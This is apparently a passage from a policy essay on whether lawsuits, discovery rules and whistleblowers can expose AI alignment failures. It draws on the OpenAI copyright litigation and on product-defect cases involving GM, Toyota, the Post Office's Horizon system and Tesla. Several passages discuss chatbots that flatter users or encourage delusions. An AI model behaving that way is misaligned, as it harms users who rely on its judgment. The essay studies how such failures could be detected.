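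Lawyers in a sycophancy case could cite this ruling, though other courts do not have to follow it. They might have a stronger argument for a broad sample than a newspaper does, because a newspaper can search for its own articles, while flattery has no fixed wording to search for. Measuring how common flattery is also requires ordinary conversations as well as sycophantic ones.

Courts sometimes refuse requests for data, even small ones. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) notes that Wang refused to make The New York Times hand over logs of its own use of AI. There were only about 80,000 entries, but she estimated that checking them for privileged material would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She also found that the logs were not relevant to the central issue in the case.

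In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered the company to produce parts of its president's journal. The order for older logs is encouraging for anyone investigating a failure that a developer has already fixed, because old logs could show how a chatbot behaved before the fix, even though tests of the current version might reveal nothing.

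### What the company can keep back

American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer if their purpose is to get or give legal advice, but that protection does not cover every sensitive message at a company. In October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce emails and Slack messages about training and the deletion of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she found most of the requested documents did not qualify as legal advice.

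OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about why it deleted the books were harder to obtain. Stein (2026) sets out the history in *Opinion & Order*. An employee downloaded the books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the two datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024, its lawyers told the authors that it had deleted them because it no longer used them. When the authors sought sworn testimony about the reason, OpenAI refused to explain, and it later withdrew its lawyers' statement.

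Wang decided that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the lawyers' messages secret. Stein told the company at a hearing that its wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), but he overruled Wang in February 2026. He held that OpenAI had not revealed any legal advice by mentioning "non-use". OpenAI had also promised not to argue in its defense that it believed its conduct was legal, which might have forced it to reveal the advice.

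In a sycophancy case, an engineer's warning that a model seemed too agreeable would probably not be privileged, but a lawyer's memo on the legal risk of releasing it probably would. The privilege covers the communication and not the facts behind it, so the plaintiff could still ask what the company had found in its tests, but might never learn what its lawyers advised it to do about the results.

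Other evidence may have disappeared. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of the deleted book datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The news organisations have also asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted ChatGPT logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

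OpenAI has made a similar accusation against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is suing OpenAI for allegedly trying to block competition. In February 2026, OpenAI alleged that xAI had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI said that xAI used these tools for every aspect of its business, even while planning to sue.

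If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. This may help the opponent win, but it does not reveal what the evidence contained. A plaintiff who fears that evidence will be lost can ask for documents early. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster schedule in a trade-secrets suit by Apple, and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

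Discovery is often slow without such an order. The news organisations waited about 20 months between asking for ChatGPT logs and winning Stein's ruling. A developer can replace a model several times in that period, so a suit may explain an old failure without protecting users of the current version. Even after the ruling, the protective order restricts who can see the logs, and a regulator may not be among them.

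### What European claimants can demand

European claimants have a much narrower right to see a company's files than American claimants do. Zambrano notes that in civil-law countries, which include most of the European Union, a judge controls how evidence is gathered and the parties cannot take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. English courts order more disclosure. A party must usually disclose documents that harm its case as well as those that help it, but depositions are rare.

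The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives more help to people injured by defective products, including a disclosure rule that has no equivalent in the 1985 directive. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update after that date may bring an older AI system under the new rules. Member states must put the new directive into national law, and their courts will decide how much evidence a claimant needs.

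Suppose the man with the battery lived in Germany and used a chatbot launched in 2027. He would have to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as was necessary and proportionate, and it would have to consider trade secrets. He could probably ask for the tests of the model he had used, but a request for millions of strangers' conversations would be much harder to justify.

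If the developer refused a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume that the chatbot was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the man showed that this was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could try to rebut either presumption.

These presumptions make it easier to win compensation, but they may also reduce what the public learns. A developer with a damaging internal report might rather accept the presumption and pay the man than show him the report. An American judge could also penalise a company that withheld evidence, but the plaintiff's lawyers there would usually have more ways to keep looking for it.

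The directive also limits which harms people can claim for. It covers medically recognised psychological injury, so the man's breakdown could count. It excludes purely financial loss, so he probably could not recover the savings he spent on the battery. Users who had only lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice would need another legal basis.

A consumer organisation could bring a claim for many users under the Representative Actions Directive. The organisation must first provide the evidence reasonably available to it and indicate that the defendant or a third party holds more. The court can then order disclosure under national rules, subject to confidentiality and proportionality limits, and can penalise a company that refuses. The request must still be targeted, so an organisation that suspects a failure scattered across many users needs some evidence before it can make one.

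Users can collect some of that evidence themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient who was thinking of suing his dentist was entitled to his dental records without giving a reason. A ChatGPT user could ask for his conversations and probably for any moderation flags attached to them, though OpenAI may try to withhold details that reveal trade secrets.

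If a thousand users made such requests and gave the results to a consumer organisation, it could look for a pattern before anyone had sued. It could not use their conversations to estimate how common the failure was, because the users would have volunteered. The users also could not obtain the developer's test results or messages about the launch through these requests, because those are not users' personal data.

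A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let people ask a court for evidence about high-risk AI systems before suing. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

European claimants can also seek evidence in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court can order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for use in a foreign case. A German claimant could therefore ask a federal judge in San Francisco for OpenAI's test results. The judge may refuse, especially if the request looks like an attempt to get around German limits on evidence.

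## Have lawsuits found defects that regulators missed?

Private lawsuits have exposed dangerous defects that regulators overlooked. The clearest example is a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. Suits over Toyota's throttle software, the British Post Office's accounting system and Tesla's Autopilot also produced evidence that officials did not have. But Toyota has always denied that its software was at fault, and no regulator was responsible for checking the Post Office's system. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating without a suit, by testing the cars. These cases are famous because damaging evidence emerged, so they can show how a suit uncovers a defect but not how often that happens.

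### GM's ignition switch

GM's ignition switch turned so easily that a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and air bags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* summarises a report that GM commissioned from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. He found that a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. GM soon learned that cars were stalling, but it treated this as a nuisance because its engineers thought drivers could still steer. For years they did not realise that a stalled car's air bags would not inflate.

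The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had enough information to connect the two. Between 2003 and the 2014 recall, it received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). Many concerned other faults, but some described this one exactly. In June 2005, a customer wrote that her Chevrolet Cobalt would shut off "with the slightest touch" while moving.

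Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, worked out the rest in February 2007 while investigating a crash that had killed two teenagers. He found the switch in the "accessory" position and the air bags still folded. He then found five complaints about the Cobalt's switch on NHTSA's website and a GM bulletin warning dealers about it. GM sent his report to NHTSA that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither noted his explanation. Investigators NHTSA had hired to study the same crash also raised his explanation as a possibility, but the office that decides which defects to pursue told the inspector general that its staff had not reviewed their report.

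In November 2007 an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate air bags in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes and four deaths, but the panel declined to investigate and did not record why. Staff later said that the panel had misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to inflate. The employee assigned to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

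The inspector general blamed weak training and supervision as well as poor data. By 2014, one employee was screening about 330 complaints a day and setting aside roughly 90% of them. Some staff who analysed air-bag failures had no training in air bags. NHTSA also failed to read 12 of 13 potentially relevant reports from 2012 and 2013, mostly because GM had changed its file format and NHTSA's software could not open the new one. NHTSA's explanation was that GM had not told it in time about the link between the switch and the air bags. The inspector general did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have.

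Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in March 2010 after her Cobalt lost power in Georgia and veered into oncoming traffic. According to Claims Journal, her family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, sued GM in June 2011. He first suspected the power steering, because GM had recalled the Cobalt for that. Data from the car's recorder then showed that the whole car had lost power, so he started asking about the ignition. GM resisted until a judge overruled its objections in February 2013. Cooper eventually obtained more than 32,000 pages of documents and questioned about a dozen GM engineers under oath.

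The most important evidence came when Mark Hood, an engineer working for the Meltons, compared Brooke Melton's switch with a newer one. They had the same part number, but X-rays showed that their insides were different. According to Valukas, GM's outside lawyers called this finding a "bombshell". DeGiorgio had approved a change in 2006 that made the switch harder to turn, but had kept the same part number. He denied under oath making any change. Another GM engineer had noticed that the air-bag failures stopped after the 2007 model year but could not explain why, because GM's records did not show that the switch had changed.

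The public did not learn of it for months. A protective order prevented Cooper from sharing confidential documents, and GM reached a confidential settlement with the Meltons in September 2013, two months before the trial date. GM recalled almost 800,000 cars the following February, nearly four years after Melton died and seven years after Young wrote his report. Cooper then wrote to regulators that other models had the same fault. Six days later GM more than doubled the recall, which grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the death toll at 124 or more.

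Cooper told Safety Research & Strategies in *Why Civil Litigation Matters to Safety* that he believes GM would not have recalled the cars without the suit. The firm's president, Sean Kane, agrees, but he worked as a consultant on the case. Valukas's report is stronger evidence because GM paid for it and had little reason to credit an opponent's expert. GM might still have found the cause by itself, because its lawyers had been pressing for an investigation since 2011. But that investigation had made no progress in two years when Hood's finding arrived.

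### Toyota's throttle software

In the early 2000s Toyota began using software to control the throttle, which sets the engine's power. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the US Senate that complaints of cars speeding up on their own rose fourfold in some models (*Statement of Clarence M. Ditlow on Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, 2010). He said that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had rejected four of five petitions to investigate, and that its inquiries had led to a recall of floor mats but not of vehicles. He also criticised it for dismissing cases in which drivers said the brakes could not stop the car. NHTSA had relied on a 1989 study that blamed drivers for pressing the wrong pedal, but the cars in that study had no electronic throttles.

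In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Toyota-made Lexus. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, and NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) reports that NASA found no "smoking gun" but did not rule out a software fault. But the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

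A lawsuit over an earlier crash tested that conclusion. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, she said, it would not slow down. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs about how Toyota had developed the software. The plaintiffs' other software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer whose team spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that guards stopped anyone from taking paper in or out.

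Barr's team had more time and better information than NASA. Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several things that NASA did not know. Toyota had told NASA that the Camry's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, but the 2005 model had none. Toyota also said that the software used 41% of one critical area of memory, while Barr calculated up to 94%. Unlike NASA, Barr's team received the code for a second chip that was supposed to catch the main chip's mistakes.

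Barr's explanation of the crash starts with a memory error. The Camry's software ran 24 programs, or "tasks", at once. One of them, which the court called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the safeguards. If a single bit of memory changed from 0 to 1, Task X could stop while another task held the throttle at its last setting. The accelerator pedal would then have no effect, and the safeguards inside Task X would stop too. The second chip could still cut the power, but only if it detected a change in the brake signal. A driver who was already braking would have to take her foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. When the plaintiffs' experts stopped Task X in a test car, the car accelerated from 68 miles per hour to more than 90.

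In October 2013, six years after the crash, the jury awarded $3 million. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before they could. Much of the evidence became public because the case went to trial, though the source code stayed confidential.

The finding is still disputed because nobody could show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. Restarting the car would have erased any trace. Barr acknowledged he could not be certain which software defect was responsible. He inferred a software fault from the lack of a mechanical problem, a witness's account of Bookout braking, and the tyre marks, one of which was 150 feet long. Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late, and its expert said no realistic software fault could explain the crash. The jurors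 had to decide only which account was more likely. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought they had decided partly because of the tyre marks, so the verdict may not be strong evidence of what they thought of the code.

Koopman estimated how often such cars would suffer dangerous hardware faults. If Toyota built 430,000 Camrys in a year and each ran for an hour a day, together they would run for about 157 million hours a year. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, they would have about 31 dangerous faults a year. This is a good reason to design better safeguards, but most of these faults might never stop Task X, and the safeguards Toyota already had would catch some of them.

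The suit may therefore have produced a false positive, blaming a defect that had not caused the harm. Suppose 1,000 drivers crash and each sincerely believes she was braking, but 990 pressed the wrong pedal and only 10 had a software failure. An expert examining the code would find the same bugs in all 1,000 cars, and could not use them to identify the 10. A Toyota witness conceded that all car software has bugs, so a skilled team with 18 months to look was bound to find some. To find out whether the bugs cause crashes, researchers would have to compare similar cars with and without the software, and allow for the effect of publicity on complaints.

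Official findings do not settle whether the throttle software was at fault either. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to end a criminal investigation, but that case was about floor mats and sticking pedals. In 2012 it had settled a class action by owners for $1.6 billion while denying their claims. As of September 2014, Koopman knew of no other case about the throttle software that had reached trial. The suit clearly produced information that NASA lacked, but it is much less clear that the jury drew the right conclusion from it.

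Lawsuits over chatbots could have the same problem, because lawyers who search enough conversations will find some in which a chatbot gave alarming answers to a person whose breakdown had other causes.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office, which the government owns, introduced an accounting system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Many said the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so each believed the problem was theirs alone.

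No regulator was responsible for checking the Horizon software. The Post Office investigated shortfalls and brought most of the prosecutions itself, and English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Horizon suit therefore filled a gap in oversight more than it corrected a regulator's mistake.

There were signs of trouble before the suit. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office under pressure from members of Parliament, reported in 2013 that two bugs had affected 76 branches. But the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable.

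Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led a group claim that eventually had 555 claimants, and Therium, a litigation funder, paid for it. The High Court made a group litigation order in March 2017, and the claimants then asked for Fujitsu's "known error log", in which its staff recorded faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office at first resisted, and its lawyers questioned whether the log was relevant or even existed. The claimants' computer expert, Jason Coyne, later used thousands of entries from the log to show how bugs had changed branch accounts. In one incident in Dalmellington, Scotland, Horizon recorded an £8,000 transfer four times and left a false £24,000 shortfall.

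On 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of the Horizon software, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had bugs that could cause shortfalls, and only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. Experts for both sides had agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied.

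These findings became public because the claimants took the case to trial. They settled on 11 December, after Fraser had heard the evidence and five days before the judgment came out. If they had accepted a similar deal in 2017, there would have been no judgment. The Court of Appeal relied heavily on the findings when it quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. By then, some sub-postmasters had waited two decades to clear their names.

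The claimants received little of the £57.75 million that the Post Office paid. About £46 million, or 80%, went on the cost of bringing the case, including lawyers' fees and the funder's return. Sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had bankrupted could hardly have paid for the case themselves. The remaining £11.75 million averaged about £21,000 per claimant, and some had lost their homes and businesses. The government later set up a further compensation scheme for the claimants.

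### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Federal regulators already knew that Autopilot had weaknesses. They had investigated a series of serious crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. But nobody outside Tesla had a record of what this car had detected before it crashed. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had automatically sent such a record to Tesla's servers within moments and marked its own copy for deletion.

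The police nearly obtained the crash data. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted. Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it did not have the full record. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol, and their lawyers enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly. Within minutes, he found the record in a copy of one computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

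Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it. In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida was not persuaded that Tesla had acted deliberately, but she found it negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. In October 2025 a Florida state judge penalised Tesla in another fatal-crash suit for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing, as Bolado (2025) reported in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*.

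The record showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles per hour, it would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that the same video showed he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

The jury heard the case in the summer of 2025, more than six years after the crash. It found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered the company to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

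Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

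Of these four cases, Tesla's is the closest to an alignment failure, because Autopilot uses trained neural networks to recognise what is on the road. But the plaintiffs also blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which was the company's decision. The suit revealed what Autopilot had detected in one crash and how hard it was to get that information from Tesla, but it did not reveal that Autopilot could fail.

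### Volkswagen, where testers got there first

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. The cars passed, so regulators who relied on laboratory tests approved them. Drivers could not tell that anything was wrong, and nobody harmed by the extra pollution could have traced it to a particular car.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the tests, hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. Instead, one of the two Volkswagens tested emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted up to 20 times the limit.

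The researchers published their results in May 2014, and California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed fix. California tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators had threatened not to approve its models for the next year. Owners brought class actions after researchers and regulators had exposed the fraud, and a 2016 settlement offered them up to about $10 billion in buybacks and compensation.

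Outside testers can look for a failure before anyone has complained. They can test chatbots this way too, because anyone with an account can send the same questions thousands of times. However, very long conversations and withdrawn models would be harder to test than a car that is still on the road.

### What an AI case would lack

In all four suits, somebody had suffered a loss they could not ignore. After a fatal crash, police, insurers and relatives want an explanation, and a sub-postmaster knew exactly how much money Horizon showed as missing. A family that finds alarming chatbot conversations after a suicide is in a similar position. But a user who made a bad investment because a chatbot praised it may never connect the loss to the chatbot.

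The plaintiffs also had physical evidence for an expert to examine. Hood needed only two switches and an X-ray machine, and the Tesla plaintiffs found a computer in police storage. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data, and that he could not repeat his discovery with a crash that happened today. An AI user, by contrast, has at most a copy of the conversation. If the developer says that it no longer has the relevant version of the model, an outside expert cannot recover it from the user's phone.

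AI plaintiffs could hire experts, but the work would probably look more like Barr's than Hood's. Hood had to check whether two switches matched. Evidence about a model's behaviour would mostly be statistical, so it would be expensive to gather and the developer's experts could dispute every step.

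## How often are lawsuits the first to uncover wrongdoing?

Lawsuits are rarely the first to uncover corporate fraud, the type of wrongdoing with the best available count. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, and found that law firms were first in only five cases.

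### Who revealed the frauds

The three economists started with 2,171 class actions in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million, and some others that did not fit. These filters removed most of the suits likely to be frivolous. The remaining suits still only allege fraud, because the companies almost always settled without admitting anything.

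For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the scandal to light. Sometimes this was not the person the press called the whistleblower. The researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, the energy company, although Sherron Watkins became known for it. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the first revelation they had identified.

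In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table shows who first revealed it in the other 152.

| Who first revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| The media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
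| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |

The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them with 17 extra cases in which short selling had risen sharply before the news broke. The law firms' share falls to 2.3% when larger frauds get more weight, and to 1.8% among the 112 cases with the clearest evidence of who uncovered the fraud first.

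Dyck and colleagues think the difficulty of getting information explains much of this. An employee may come across a fraud at work, and an industry regulator may find one while checking something else, but a lawyer outside the company has to go looking for it.

All 216 frauds in the sample led to a class action, so the sample should, if anything, overstate how often lawyers uncover fraud. Even so, someone else had almost always uncovered the fraud before the lawyers did. Law firms routinely file these suits after a company's share price drops, when the bad news is usually already out. A 1995 law also requires shareholders to produce evidence before they can get discovery, so they can't use the company's files to find out whether there was a fraud.

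That law does not apply to suits over defective products, so those suits may uncover wrongdoing more often. A family suing over a death can start with one suspected defect and find another in discovery, as Brooke Melton's parents did with GM. Chatbot users also have records of their own conversations, while shareholders usually have no inside evidence. But all shareholders can see from a sharp fall in the share price that something is wrong, and users of a sycophantic chatbot get no such signal.

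Short sellers, analysts and auditors, who revealed 59 of the cases in the table, have no obvious counterpart in AI. They study companies' finances and might never look at how a model behaves. But even among the remaining cases, law firms revealed only 5%.

The study also leaves out what a lawsuit adds after someone else has exposed the wrongdoing. If a newspaper had been first to report GM's faulty switch, this method would not have counted anything the Meltons' lawyer went on to find. Dyck and colleagues warn that private suits may be useful for punishing fraud and for making other people's accusations more credible. Still, based on their figures, a country that relied on lawsuits alone to find fraud would probably miss most of it.

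### The frauds nobody finds

The 216 cases include only frauds that somebody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the scandal, these companies had to hire new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely.

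The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, which earlier studies of its audits support. They then compared how often companies in each group were found to have committed fraud that began before the scandal. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients but at only 1% of other companies. If the true rate was the same in both groups, normal scrutiny would have caught at most a third of the frauds, since even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients might have missed some.

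Their best estimate was that about one-third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate depends on what counts as fraud: it was 29% for frauds that auditors detected and 52% for cases in which the SEC had taken action over a company's accounts.

Law firms were the first to reveal 2.3% of the 216 detected frauds. If two-thirds of frauds stay hidden, law firms are the first to reveal fewer than 1% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because the two studies define fraud slightly differently. Employees and regulators also miss most frauds, so even a small contribution from lawsuits could be useful.

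### Rewards for insiders

Employees revealed more of the frauds than any other group. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name is known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed as a result. Many said they would not reveal a fraud again.

Some could hope for a large reward. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, allows qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and receives 15% to 30% of any money recovered. In three of the study's qui tam cases, whistleblowers had already received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

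These suits are most common where the government pays much of the bill, as in healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The rewards did not seem to encourage weak claims, since a smaller share of suits looked frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere.

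However, the 41% represents only seven of 17 cases, and with three fewer it would have been 24%. Also, not every healthcare whistleblower came forward for a reward. At HealthSouth, a hospital company, a vice-president who had taken part in the fraud seems to have wanted to limit his own legal trouble. The evidence that rewards work is promising, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

A qui tam suit is a private lawsuit, but the study counts the person who brings one as an employee. About five of the employee cases involved such suits. Counting all of them as discoveries by lawsuit would raise private litigation's share to about 7%, still well below the employees' share.

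Job protection alone did not visibly raise the share of frauds revealed by employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder to fire employees who reported fraud at public companies, but that share fell from 18% before the law to 13% after it. Employees revealed only five frauds in the later period, so the fall may be due to chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little for an employee whose colleagues shun her, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

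### What this could mean for AI companies

Employees of AI companies are well placed to reveal undisclosed failures. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a group that supports whistleblowers at these companies, argues that employees can detect risks much better than regulators. Employees can see test results and internal messages without a court order, but may have a lot to lose by speaking up.

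In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares make up much of the pay at many AI companies, and employees often can't sell them without the company's help.

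Existing law protects only some of these employees. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct, and a chatbot can flatter users without anyone breaking the law. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, also covers some reports of danger, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that the danger must be catastrophic and that the law leaves out most people working at AI companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. An engineer who found that a model was encouraging delusions in thousands of users might get no protection from either law.

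Congress has been considering a broader rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. None of these had become law by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

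Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if their employer has broken no law. A company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify important gaps. The bill applies only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, but it doesn't define that phrase. It may not cover researchers at outside organisations that test models, though they could be among the first to notice a failure. It protects reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to the public, so a regulator might learn of a failure that users never hear about.

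The remedies that Gitau and colleagues describe, such as getting a job back with double back pay, compensate employees for retaliation but do not reward them for information. If the fraud study is a good guide, compensation is less effective than rewards at getting employees to speak. However, AI employees have so much money at stake that protecting their shares might make more difference than job protection did in 2002.

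One AI-related proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties for breaking export rules on computer chips, according to Lawfare. Whistleblowers would report to a government agency and leave it to investigate, so this would not be a qui tam system. The act would not directly address alignment failures.

Extending qui tam suits to alignment failures would be difficult because there is often no money for the government to recover. An employee might be able to use the existing law if a developer had lied about a model's safety to sell it to a federal agency, but most chatbot users are private customers. Congress or a state could instead offer a share of the fines for breaking AI safety laws. But 15% to 30% of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be only $150,000 to $300,000, so someone with $2 million in shares at risk might reasonably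 keep quiet.

### What journalists find in court files

Even when a lawsuit is not the first sign of wrongdoing, it can give journalists evidence of how serious the wrongdoing is. In *Law as Source*, Shapira (2018) describes how the Boston Globe investigated child sexual abuse by Catholic priests. Its reporters counted the lawsuits against individual priests and saw a pattern. They then found internal Church documents, attached to court filings, showing that senior clergy had covered up the abuse. Many victims had already sued, but their suits had not made the scale of the abuse public.

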